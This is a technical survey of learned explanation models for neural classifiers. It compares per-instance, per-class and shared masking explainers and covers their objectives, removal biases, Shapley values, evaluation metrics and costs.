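# Per-instance, per-class and per-dataset explainers: how the scope of a learned explanation model affects accuracy and cost

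## What a learned explainer is and what its scope means

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a score for every class in its training data, such as 0.9 for "dog" and 0.02 for "cat". A deep network has millions of parameters, and nobody can tell by reading them whether the dog's head, its lead or the lawn behind it produced the 0.9. A learned explainer is an additional set of parameters that a researcher fits to find out which parts of the picture produced the score. It can be as small as a grid of numbers laid over one picture or as large as a second neural network.

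The classifier is then the explained model. It is already trained, and its weights stay frozen while the explainer learns from its outputs. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) calls such explainers post-hoc and distinguishes them from self-explanatory models, which contain an explanation module trained together with the predictor. This joint training influences what the model learns to predict, whereas a post-hoc explainer leaves the predictions unchanged.

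Explaining a classifier is useful even when its accuracy is high. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, describe a dataset in which "polar bear" is the only class with snow in the picture. A classifier could label every polar bear correctly by detecting snow and ignoring the bear, and its accuracy on that dataset would not reveal this.

An explainer's scope is what it is fitted to, which can be a single input, one class, a whole dataset, or several datasets and models. Scope determines when the computation happens. It may also affect how accurate the explanations are, but this is harder to establish, partly because "accurate" has several meanings for an explanation.

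### Attributions and masks

An attribution gives each feature of the input a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. A feature may be a pixel or square patch in an image, a word or word fragment (a token) in a text, a column in a table, or an edge in a graph. In Camburu's example, a sentiment model predicts four stars for "The movie was very good". One attribution gives "good" a score of 3 and "very" a score of 1, which add up to the prediction. Some methods return only the subset of features, here "very" and "good", without scores.

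A classifier outputs a score for each class, and an attribution explains one of those scores. An explanation of the score for one named class is called class-specific. For example, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, show a photograph of two birds that ResNet-50, a standard image network, scored 100% for "bird" and 39% for "person". Their map for "person" mostly highlights the left-hand bird.

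A mask is a map of values between 0 and 1 that says how much of each feature to keep. Dabkowski and Gal apply it as

$$E = X \odot M + A \odot (1 - M)$$

where X is the image, M the mask, ⊙ multiplication pixel by pixel, and A a substitute image, such as a blurred copy, that shows through wherever the mask is low. Fitting the explainer means adjusting M until the classifier's response to E meets some target, and Dabkowski and Gal name two. One is the smallest region that on its own still allows a confident classification. The other is the smallest region whose removal prevents one. On a photograph of seals the two come out very differently. Part of one seal's face, with whiskers, keeps the classifier more than 90% confident, but destroying the prediction takes a much larger region, because the evidence for "seal" has to go everywhere. Neither region is wrong. Dabkowski and Gal ask for a mask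 that does well on both counts.

### What it means to remove a feature

Both targets involve removing part of the input. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 explanation methods all work by withholding some features and observing how the output changes. Most models, however, accept only complete inputs. A convolutional network, for example, slides its filters over a full rectangle of pixels, so the researcher has to replace any removed pixels with other values.

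The simplest way to fill a gap in an image is with black or grey pixels. Other methods blur the region, fill it with plausible content from a generative model, or average the prediction over values from other examples in the data. Another option, which takes more computation, is to train a surrogate, a separate model that imitates the explained model's outputs but accepts inputs with gaps. For text, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) replaces words with a mask token, a placeholder whose form depends on the language model's architecture. In a table, the column's mean can replace the missing value.

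None of these is neutral. Covert and colleagues point out that blurring leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains in place, so the model still receives some of the information the researcher meant to remove. A constant colour can add evidence. Dabkowski and Gal note that a green patch may pass for grass and raise the score for "giraffe". *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) measured how such replacements affect predictions. When the researchers blacked out random patches in a picture of a flatworm, ResNet-50 classified it as a crossword puzzle, which the grid of black squares resembles. With a quarter of an image masked, the network's predictions were largely unrelated to it. They also tested LIME, a method that switches image regions on and off and fits a small linear model to the responses, with eight different filling colours. For the ResNet, the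 resulting explanations agreed with one another hardly better than random ones.

Vision transformers process an image as a set of patches, so patches can be left out of the input altogether. Jain and colleagues found that this removes most of the bias. Retraining a convolutional network on masked images also helps, but the explanation then describes a different model from the one in use. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, report the same problem in medicine, where a classifier that correctly found a brain tumour switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant patches, even though the tumour was still visible. They fit one linear layer to the frozen model's outputs so that its prediction for a masked scan matches its prediction for the clean one. This takes little compute, and on their benchmarks it performed about as well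 as retraining and sometimes better.

An explanation therefore always depends on both the model and how features are removed. If two explainers fill in removed features differently, comparing the explainers also partly compares their fillings.

### The Shapley value

Removing one feature at a time gives a poor account of features that work together or duplicate each other. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which features can be added. In the form that Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, use, the value of feature i for an input x with d features is

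$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq [d]\setminus\{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl(f(x_{S\cup\{i\}}) - f(x_S)\bigr)$$

Here S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and f(x_S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The difference on the right is how much the output changes when i is added to S. The two factors before it give each set size the same total weight and split that weight equally among the sets of that size.

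Suppose an image has two patches, A and B, and let v be the classifier's "dog" score when only certain patches are visible, with v(none) = 0.1, v(A) = 0.5, v(B) = 0.3 and v(both) = 0.9. Adding A first raises the score from 0.1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.4, and adding it second raises the score from 0.3 to 0.9, a gain of 0.6. A's average gain is therefore 0.5. B adds 0.2 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, an average of 0.3. The two averages sum to 0.8, which equals the rise in score from the empty image to the full one. Cruder summaries lack this property. For example, blanking each patch separately in the full image gives 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, which sum to 1.0 because this method counts twice the 0.2 that the patches produce only jointly.

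Two patches need four queries to the model, and each additional patch doubles that number. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches has 196 patches and about 10^59 subsets. Researchers therefore estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets, but even that is slow. *Efficient XAI Techniques* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley estimators, takes around 27 seconds for one 32-by-32-pixel image.

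### How researchers score an explanation

Researchers evaluate an explanation by testing it on the model's behaviour or comparing it with what people consider relevant, because there is no record of the network's true reasons to check it against.

Two common behavioural measures for text, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the top-ranked words are removed, so a large value is good. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept, so a small value is good, despite the name. *ERASER* averages both measures over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies them to large language models.

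Work on images relies more on the deletion and insertion curves from *RISE*. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance and plots the class probability against the fraction removed, so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion adds pixels in the same order to an empty or blurred canvas, so a large area is good. Petsiuk and colleagues use a blurred canvas for insertion because a classifier can mistake an oval region on a plain background for a balloon. For deletion they use a constant colour, since a good classifier can fill in small blurred spots from their surroundings.

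*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) writes the insertion score as the average class probability over the steps. With deletion treated likewise, the two-patch image gives these results for an explanation that ranks A first and for one that ranks B first:

| Measure | A first | B first | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (top patch removed) | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | Higher |
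| Sufficiency (top patch alone) | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | Lower |
| Insertion | (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.7 | (0.3 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.6 | Higher |
| Deletion | (0.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2 | (0.5 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.3 | Lower |

All four favour the ranking that the Shapley values imply. But they depend only on the ranking, so an attribution of 0.8 and 0.0 would do as well as the correct 0.5 and 0.3.

The measures can disagree on real images. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) observes that deletion favours sharp maps, which pick out the crucial region immediately, while insertion favours spread-out maps, which include secondary evidence early. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency differ in much the same way as the two seal masks. Comprehensiveness rewards an explainer for finding every copy of the evidence, while sufficiency rewards it for finding one adequate copy. All these tests feed the model altered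 inputs, so they have the problems of removal described above. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a softer version for text, which randomly zeroes part of each word's vector, in a proportion that depends on the word's score, instead of removing whole words.

If a learned explainer's training loss rewards masks that keep the classifier's score high on the masked image, the explainer has in effect been trained on the sufficiency test. A good sufficiency score is then weaker evidence than the same score from a method that never optimised it.

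Localisation measures rely on human judgement. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies inside the box an annotator drew around the object. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area shared by the mask and the object outline, divided by the total area they cover. Both measures favour maps that look right to people, and Petsiuk and colleagues argue that this can penalise a correct explanation. For example, if a classifier recognises cars partly by the road, a map that marks the road is correct but loses points.

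The scores can mislead, because a mask that explains nothing can outscore a real method. In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) scored six methods against object outlines in the VOC-2007 photographs, with the VGG-16 network as the explained model, and added some trivial masks for reference. A mask of all ones, which keeps the whole picture, reached an IoU of 33.7%, against 28.8% for Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient-based method. A mask of all zeros got 66.3% of the pixels right, ahead of three of the six real methods. Both figures arise simply because objects filled about a third of the average picture.

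The words people consider important can differ from the words that drive a model's prediction. On the film reviews in the ERASER benchmark, attention weights (the network's internal weighting of words) matched the human markings better than LIME did, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.417 against 0.280. But removing LIME's top words changed the prediction more, with a comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.129. DeYoung and colleagues call agreement with human markings plausibility, and they call reflecting what the model relied on faithfulness. Finding out what the explained model relied on requires faithfulness, and localisation is a rough check at best.

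### The scopes

| Scope | What the researcher fits | On which data | How often | What a new input costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-instance | A mask or small surrogate | One input and altered copies of it | Once for every input | A complete new fit |
| Per-class | One explainer for one class | Inputs chosen for that class | Once for every class | One run of that class's explainer |
| Per-dataset (shared) | One explainer for all classes | Many inputs of all classes | Once for every explained model | One forward pass |
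| Across datasets and models | One explainer for several datasets or explained models | Inputs from several datasets, or outputs of several models | Once, with possible adaptation later | One forward pass, plus any adaptation |

The first and third rows differ greatly in speed. Dabkowski and Gal estimate that optimising a mask for one image takes more than 100 iterations, whereas their trained masking network handles more than 100 images a second. The table omits methods that require no fitting, such as RISE, which averages random masks, and Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with activations. Both work on one input at a time, and experiments on learned explainers use them mostly as baselines.

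A class-specific explanation does not have to come from a per-class explainer, though the two terms are easy to confuse. The network that Stalder and colleagues trained is a per-dataset explainer that produces a separate mask for each of the twenty VOC classes in a single pass.

### Local and global explanations

An older division separates local explanations, which concern a single prediction, from global ones, which describe a model's behaviour as a whole. Camburu calls this division "scope", which is easy to confuse with the range of data used to fit the explainer. The two need separate names because an explainer can be fitted to a whole dataset and still give local explanations. L2X, for example, trains a selector network on a whole dataset, and the selector then picks out the important features of each input separately. Camburu correctly lists it among the instance-wise, or local, methods.

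A shared explainer computes each mask from the input picture, so it returns different masks for two pictures of dogs. A decision tree that imitates a neural network also needs only one fit on the whole dataset, but the tree itself is the explanation and stays the same for every input. Clustering many per-instance explanations can also produce a global description. A shared explainer may well miss what is peculiar to an input, but the cause would be its training or capacity. Calling it "global" would wrongly suggest that it averages over the dataset and must miss such details.

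### What "amortised" means

Papers on shared explainers often call them amortised. To amortise a cost is to spread it out, and Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, traces the technical use of the word to variational inference, a branch of statistics. In the general problem, each context x has an objective f(y; x), and the goal is to find the y that minimises it. Solving from scratch means running a new iterative search for each x. An amortised method trains a model on many contexts to predict the solution directly, which works to the extent that similar contexts have similar solutions. In explanation, x is the input, y is the mask or attribution, and f is the loss that defines a good one. A per-instance explainer searches for a new y for each input, while a shared explainer searches once for the parameters of a network that outputs y.

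Sharing can greatly reduce computing time. In Amos's example, a batch of 1,024 problems from a small image model takes 8 seconds to solve from scratch and 0.4 milliseconds to predict at the same quality. Chuang and colleagues compare explanation methods on Adult, a table with 13 features. SHAP with 4,000 permutations took 0.99 seconds per row, while an amortised explainer called CoRTX took 0.00015 seconds, about 6,600 times less. Only part of that speedup requires sharing, because SHEAR, a faster method that still works row by row, took 0.014 seconds, about 70 times less than SHAP. SHEAR was also slightly more accurate than SHAP (an error of 0.0019 against 0.0021), while CoRTX was less accurate than both, with an error of 0.007.

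That higher error is an example of the amortisation gap, the loss in quality from using a shared network's output instead of the best explanation for the given input. The times also exclude training the shared explainer, which saves time overall only if it is used on enough inputs. Amos also describes an intermediate design. Unlike a fully amortised model, which only predicts, a semi-amortised model still uses the objective after training, typically to improve its answer for a particular input over a few steps.

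## Explainers fitted to a single input

A mask fitted to a single image has only a few hundred parameters. Per-class and per-dataset explainers reuse much of the loss function used to fit it.

### Fitting a mask step by step

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, turn the two mask targets from the seal photograph into a deletion game, which destroys the prediction with as little blurring as possible, and a preservation game, which keeps just enough of the picture to maintain it. For the deletion game on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the procedure runs as follows:

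1. Start with a grid of 28 by 28 numbers between 0 and 1, where 1 means "keep". The first grid blurs a disc in the middle of the picture, the smallest one that lowers the class score by 99% as much as blurring everything would.
2. Enlarge the grid eightfold to the size of the picture, smooth it, and blur the picture wherever the mask is low.
3. Shift the picture against the mask by up to three pixels, at random.
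4. Run the blurred picture through the frozen classifier and read off the probability of the chosen class.
5. Add one penalty for the blurred area and another for roughness, meaning abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values.
6. Compute the gradient of the total with respect to the numbers in the grid, move them a small step downhill, and return to step 2.

Fong and Vedaldi stop after 300 rounds. The total that they minimise is

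$$\lambda_1\|1-m\|_1+\lambda_2\sum_u\|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta+\mathbb{E}_\tau\bigl[f_c(\Phi(x_0(\cdot-\tau),m))\bigr]$$

Here x₀ is the picture, m the mask, Φ the blurring, τ the random shift and f_c the probability of class c. The first term measures the blurred area and the second measures the mask's roughness. Their weights are λ₁ = 10⁻⁴ and λ₂ = 10⁻², with β = 3.

Anyone can check the resulting mask by blurring the region it marks and querying the classifier again. Fong and Vedaldi did this with a photograph of a truck in which a gradient-based method highlighted the back bumper. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the truck score from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box placed according to their own mask lowered it substantially.

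### Fixing the area in advance

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are awkward, because they trade area against roughness and score, and the three have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, with no clear way to compare them. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, therefore choose the area first and look for the mask of exactly that size that gives the highest score. This is the preservation game with a fixed budget:

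$$m_a=\arg\max_{m}\;\Phi(m\otimes x)-\lambda\,\|\mathrm{vecsort}(m)-r_a\|^2$$

In this formula Φ is the classifier's score and m ⊗ x is the blurred picture. The penalty sorts the mask values from low to high and compares them with a template r_a, which has zeros followed by the required share of ones. For example, if a four-pixel mask has values 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8 and the target area is one half, the sorted values are 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the template is 0, 0, 1, 1, and the penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.10. The penalty is zero only when any two pixels are fully on and the other two are fully off. The remaining weight, λ, only enforces the area. Fong and colleagues start it at 300 and double it twice during the fit. They also need no roughness penalty, because they build each mask from soft-edged discs that cannot change abruptly.

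Each fit starts from a mask of all ones and takes 1,600 gradient steps. Fong and colleagues fit masks of six areas, from 5% to 80% of the picture, and report the smallest one that matches the score of the unaltered picture, which they call the extremal mask. The six fits take 9,600 gradient steps for one class in one picture. Stalder and colleagues describe their shared explainer as orders of magnitude more efficient than such methods.

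The "no smaller region" property applies to the true optimum, though. Gradient descent through a deep network may stop at a local optimum, and a grid of six areas is coarse. In one of the paper's examples, the best 15% of a porcupine photograph scored higher than the whole photograph.

### Local surrogates: LIME and KernelSHAP

Unlike mask fitting, which needs gradients from the explained model, a local surrogate needs only the model's outputs. The researcher makes many copies of one input, hides random features in each, and records the explained model's score for each copy. The researcher then fits a small linear model that predicts the score from which features are present, and uses its coefficients as the attribution.

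Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, ran LIME on text classifiers, and the supplement to their paper gives the objective:

$$\min_{g}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi(x,\tilde x_i)\bigl(g(\tilde x_i)-f(\tilde x_i)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

The copies are x̃₁ to x̃_N, f is the model's probability for the predicted class, and g is the linear surrogate. The weight π shrinks as a copy loses more of the original words, so the fit is closest near the input. Ω keeps the surrogate simple. With more than six features, it is a ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients. Hase and colleagues allowed LIME 996 queries per text, while Fong and Vedaldi give a figure of 5,000 per image.

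KernelSHAP fits the same kind of surrogate with different weights, chosen so that the coefficients come out as Shapley values. For d features it minimises

$$\sum_{S}\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}\Bigl(\phi_0+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i-f(x_S)\Bigr)^2$$

where S runs over every set of features except the empty and the full one. For those two the weight would be infinite, so the method requires the surrogate to match the model on them exactly.

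In the two-patch image, the classifier's score was 0.1 with no patch visible, 0.5 with A, 0.3 with B and 0.9 with both. The surrogate must match the first and last scores exactly, so φ₀ is 0.1 and φ_A and φ_B sum to 0.8. The single-patch scores alone would give φ_A = 0.4 and φ_B = 0.2, which is 0.2 short of that sum. The two single-patch images have equal weight, so the regression adds 0.1 to each value and returns 0.5 and 0.3, the Shapley values. LIME's weights favour copies close to the original. If they give the empty image no weight, the surrogate passes through the other three points and returns 0.6 and 0.4, which are the drops in the classifier's score when A and B are blanked one at a time.

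In practice, KernelSHAP uses a sample of the subsets. The default in the SHAP software is 2d + 2,048 subsets for d features, or 2,440 for an image of 196 patches. If the researcher fills hidden features with values from several background examples, each subset requires one query per background example.

### What fitting to one input buys

None of these methods needs a training set. A researcher needs only the model being explained and one input, which matters when data are scarce. In *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, Byra and Skibbe (2025) consider Dabkowski and Gal's masking network infeasible for small datasets because training it requires so many images.

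The researcher can also choose which class to explain. To explain "person" instead of "bird", the researcher puts the "person" score into the loss and fits the explainer again. The target can be any single number that the network computes. Fong and colleagues also use their method to find which internal channels matter for a class.

A per-instance explainer also makes no generalisation error, because it is used only on the input it was fitted to. Hase and colleagues tried a trained explainer network in early experiments but dropped it because it did far worse than fitting each text separately. They give no figures, so this is weak evidence about shared explainers in general. Their evidence for per-input search is stronger. They start ten searches from random selections of words, swap a kept word for a hidden one, and accept the swap if the sufficiency or comprehensiveness score improves.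 On film-review sentences short enough to check every selection, the search used 1,000 queries to find the best possible sufficiency and come within 0.01 percentage points of the best comprehensiveness. LIME fell about three percentage points short on both.

Fitting an explainer to a single input removes the error of generalising across inputs, but the search can still miss the best explanation when the input is long or the optimiser is weak. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, compared a gradient-based mask, fitted to one sentence at a time, with an exhaustive search on sentences of up to 25 words. The mask was optimal for only 33% of the sentences, although on average it overlapped well with the best one (an F1 score of 81%).

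### Adversarial masks and the starting point

Steps 2, 3 and 5 of the mask procedure address a failure of the plain version. Fong and Vedaldi found that with only an area penalty, the optimiser produces patterns that break the classifier. On a picture of a cup, it added swirls along the rim. On another picture, it added sharp shapes to the sky and left the pole that it should have deleted. Such patterns resemble adversarial examples, tiny changes to an input that make a network fail, and they reveal little about how the network handles ordinary pictures. Replacing pixels with a constant colour or noise produces these patterns more readily than blurring does. The coarse grid, the random shifts and the roughness penalty all make it hard for a mask to carry fine patterns. However, because each grid cell covers 8 by 8 pixels, the mask cannot trace anything thin.

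The result also depends on the starting mask, because a local search can reach different masks from different starts. Fong and Vedaldi begin with a central disc, and Fong and colleagues begin with everything visible. Byra and Skibbe measured this kind of variation using a small neural network in place of the grid. The network takes a pixel's coordinates and the desired mask area and returns the mask value at that pixel. It is still a per-instance explainer, because they train it from scratch on each image, for 4,000 epochs. When they trained it five times per image with different random starting weights, the resulting masks for some images were plausible but did not overlap at all. Each mask may well show a region that is sufficient for the prediction. A user who runs the fit once sees only one mask and has no sign that others exist, so some researchers deliberately fit several masks to an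 image.

### Inputs unlike the training data

All of these methods query the explained model on inputs with parts removed, and the biases of removal apply to explainers of every scope. Hase and colleagues argue that the resulting importance scores can depend on the model's random initial weights and training settings, although people expect them to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains the language model BERT to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, an input that never occurred in training, so the model's output for it depends largely on those initial weights and settings. The word's importance is then measured as a difference from this arbitrary output.

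Their experiments suggest that a search can exploit this. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, they drew random selections of words and kept the best. The average sufficiency was −1.5 percentage points, meaning a fragment of the text left the model more confident than the full text did. They then trained other copies of the model on both masked and complete texts, to make masked inputs familiar. The same random search now scored 15.4. On the other datasets sufficiency changed little, but comprehensiveness got worse on all of them, by up to 24 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a selection that pushes the model's confidence to 0 or 1. A per-instance search is especially vulnerable because it tries hundreds of masked copies and keeps the most extreme. Training on masked texts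 lowers accuracy by about 0.7 points and, like any retraining, has to happen before anyone relies on the model.

### Hindsight bias

Even a perfect search over familiar inputs can give a misleading explanation. Suppose a model reads a row of digits and reports whether it contains more 8s than 1s. For 8, 3, 8, 1 the answer is yes. The smallest selection that preserves this answer is a single 8, because one 8 and no 1s also gives a yes. But a model that is right on almost every row must take all the 8s and 1s into account. De Cao and colleagues call this hindsight bias, because evidence that looks dispensable once the answer is known may still have helped the model reach it.

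Their method, DiffMask, replaces the search with a small network trained on many inputs. For each token, the network reads the explained model's internal states at that position, up to a chosen layer, and predicts whether the token can go. A learned vector b, the same for all inputs, takes the place of dropped tokens. Training solves

$$\min_{\phi,b}\;\sum_{x}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[z_i\neq 0]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D\bigl[f(x)\,\|\,f(\hat x)\bigr]\le m\;\text{ for all } x$$

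where φ are the network's parameters, z_i is the mask value for token i, x̂ is the masked input, and D measures how far the output has moved. In words, the network keeps as few tokens as it can while the output stays within a tolerance m. Counting kept tokens gives no usable gradient, so De Cao and colleagues draw each z_i from a distribution that produces exact zeros some of the time and varies smoothly otherwise. A token's attribution is then its probability of a non-zero value.

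De Cao and colleagues tested DiffMask on a counting task with 10,000 rows of up to ten digits and a query naming the two digits to compare. The explained model, which is over 99% accurate, combines each digit with the query in a first layer and then reads the results in order with a recurrent layer. A plot of the first layer's outputs showed the queried digits cleanly separated from the others, so the first layer filters out irrelevant digits and the recurrent layer counts the rest. The correct explanation is therefore known, and it gives equal credit to every queried digit. Exact search diverged from it by 0.27 and DiffMask by 0.00, where 0 is perfect agreement.

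*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) repeats the test on graphs with a related method, GraphMask. The model being explained decides whether a graph has more edges of one colour than of another, and the correct explanation is every edge of those two colours.

| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
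| Exact search, one graph at a time | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GraphMask, fitted to one graph | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| GraphMask, shared | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |

The per-graph fits kept a single edge when the answer was yes and could drop every edge when it was no. GNNExplainer, a per-instance method for graphs, did much the same. Integrated gradients (last row), which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, also handles one graph at a time, but it found most of the right edges, using a cut-off tuned on validation data. Working on one input is therefore not enough to cause the errors in this test. They come from searching for a minimal subset, which integrated gradients does not do.

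On real tasks the evidence is less direct. De Cao and colleagues show a question-answering example, "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", in which exact search keeps essentially only the answer and discards the question. The Per-Sample Bottleneck, which adds noise to one input at a time, also concentrates on the answer. DiffMask keeps the question, the word "practice" and the competing place names, which looks more sensible, but this is one example. Schlichtkrull and colleagues provide a better check, using a graph network that answers questions. When they fitted GraphMask to one input at a time, 0.4% of the edges it kept were in the bottom layer and 91% were in the top layer. Yet removing all the bottom layer's edges lowered the model's accuracy by 26 points, against 7 for the top layer. The shared version of GraphMask had about half of its kept edges in the bottom layer.

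De Cao and colleagues provide a further comparison, though it is weaker evidence. When they fitted DiffMask to single sentences for a sentiment model, it masked every internal state at every layer. They attribute this to the replacement vector b, which they had also fitted to each sentence. Such a vector can supply the answer by itself, so the failure is partly due to too much freedom in choosing the replacement.

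### Whether sharing is the cure

Hase and colleagues reply that the problem lies in De Cao and colleagues' objective rather than in how it is optimised. If the best solution to an optimisation problem is unsatisfactory, the objective must have left something out, and optimising it differently will not fix that. De Cao and colleagues want to find the tokens that the model used, but their objective selects tokens that preserve the prediction. Hase and colleagues argue that once someone defines "used" formally, a search can optimise for that instead.

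The counting example supports them. For 8, 3, 8, 1, the smallest selection that preserves the answer is one 8, and so is the smallest deletion that changes it. Shapley values instead give a nonzero score to exactly the digits that the model counts. If an ideal counter outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no, each 8 gets 2/3, the 1 gets −1/3 and the 3 gets 0. KernelSHAP could compute these scores from this one row, without a training set. In this case, a per-instance explainer can therefore avoid hindsight bias by estimating Shapley values rather than finding the smallest selection or deletion.

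Sharing parameters explains only part of DiffMask's success. In the toy model, the first-layer state of a digit depends only on that digit and the query, and DiffMask processes each state separately. It therefore has no information about whether a row contains more than one 8, so it must treat all 8s alike, and dropping them all would change the answer. A shared network that read the whole row could learn to count and keep a single 8, which would satisfy the same objective with fewer tokens. Schlichtkrull and colleagues credit both the shared parameters and the lack of access to later layers, and De Cao and colleagues consider a shared mask network still prone to hindsight bias if it reads later layers. The toy results therefore do not necessarily extend to image explainers that take in the whole picture.

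*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) defends search more strongly. It argues that every evaluation metric implies an explainer that searches for the best-scoring explanation, and it recommends this approach to practitioners. Its beam search for comprehensiveness and sufficiency matched or beat LIME across several evaluations. But a good score on the metric that the search optimised does not answer De Cao and colleagues' objection, since a lone 8 has perfect sufficiency.

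A very small selection may reflect a signal the model learned rather than an artefact. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) found that classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, stay confident with 95% of the pixels masked, even though people can make out nothing meaningful in the rest. The remaining pixels contain real statistical patterns in the benchmarks, and on ImageNet, border pixels alone were enough to train and test a classifier. However, a small mask does not establish that the model relied only on that signal when it had the whole picture.

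Trained explainers can also fail in a way that a search on a frozen model does not. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed that when a shared selector is trained jointly with the predictor that evaluates its selections, the selections can encode the prediction. In the counting task, such a selector could keep an 8 whenever the answer is yes and a 3 whenever it is no. The predictor would learn this code and score perfectly, even though the 3 has no bearing on the count.

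## One masking network for a whole dataset

A shared explainer can use the same loss as a mask fitted to one picture. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, write the per-image and the shared version side by side. For one image x with label y, the researcher looks for the mask m that minimises

$$\ell(m;x,y)=\lambda_{\text{out}}L_{\text{out}}\bigl(F(x\odot(1-m)),y\bigr)+\lambda_{\text{in}}L_{\text{in}}\bigl(F(x\odot m),y\bigr)+R(m)$$

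where F is the classifier. L_in is low when F recognises the class in the kept part, L_out is low when F fails to recognise it in the removed part, and R keeps the mask small and smooth. To share the explainer, the researcher replaces m with the output of a network M with weights θ and averages the loss over N training images:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell\bigl(M_\theta(x_n);x_n,y_n\bigr)$$

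Training does not require ground-truth masks. For each image, the gradient flows back from the classifier's output, through the masked image and the mask, to θ. All images share θ, so a change that improves one mask but worsens many others raises the average loss. Training therefore favours rules that work across images.

### Dabkowski and Gal's masking network

Dabkowski and Gal trained such a network for ImageNet classifiers. For a class c, their loss has four terms:

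$$L(M)=\lambda_1\mathrm{TV}(M)+\lambda_2\mathrm{AV}(M)-\log f_c\bigl(\Phi(X,M)\bigr)+\lambda_3 f_c\bigl(\Phi(X,1-M)\bigr)^{\lambda_4}$$

TV is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring mask values, and AV is the average mask value. Φ fills the masked-out part with a substitute image, and f_c is the classifier's probability for class c. The third term is the preservation game from the per-instance methods, and the fourth is the deletion game.

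The weights are λ₁ = 10, λ₂ = 0.001 and λ₃ = 5, and the exponent is λ₄ = 0.3. The exponent matters once the mask has removed most of the evidence for the class. Lowering the remaining class probability from 1% to zero reduces the loss by about 1.26, compared with only 0.05 if the exponent were 1, so the network keeps learning to remove the remaining evidence.

The masking network is a U-Net, which shrinks a picture to a coarse map of features and then enlarges it again, adding detail from the earlier, finer maps. The shrinking half is a ResNet-50 that had already learned to classify ImageNet, and its weights stay frozen. It turns a 224-by-224-pixel picture into a 7-by-7 grid with a feature vector X_ij at each position. The user's chosen class s enters at this point, through a learned vector C_s:

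$$Y_{ij}=X_{ij}\,\sigma\bigl(X_{ij}^{T}C_s\bigr)$$

The function σ maps its input to values between 0 and 1, so features that do not match the class shrink towards zero at their positions. The enlarging half then produces a 56-by-56 mask, and interpolation scales it up to the size of the picture.

When Dabkowski and Gal trained this first design with only correct class labels, the network learned to ignore the class input and mark the dominant object. They therefore supplied a wrong class 30% of the time and applied only the area penalty in those cases. An empty mask then minimizes the loss, so the network has to use the class input. In one of their examples, the trained network returns no mask when the user asks for "Irish setter" in a picture without one.

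The substitute image also varies at random. Half the time it is a strongly blurred copy of the picture, and otherwise it is a random colour with added noise. A network trained with only one kind of substitute could adapt its masks to it.

The encoder can be a different network from the model being explained. Dabkowski and Gal trained separate masking networks for AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, all with the same ResNet-50 encoder. The AlexNet version uses ResNet-50 features to predict which regions AlexNet relies on. It does not run AlexNet on the new picture, so it cannot detect when AlexNet handles that picture in an unusual way.

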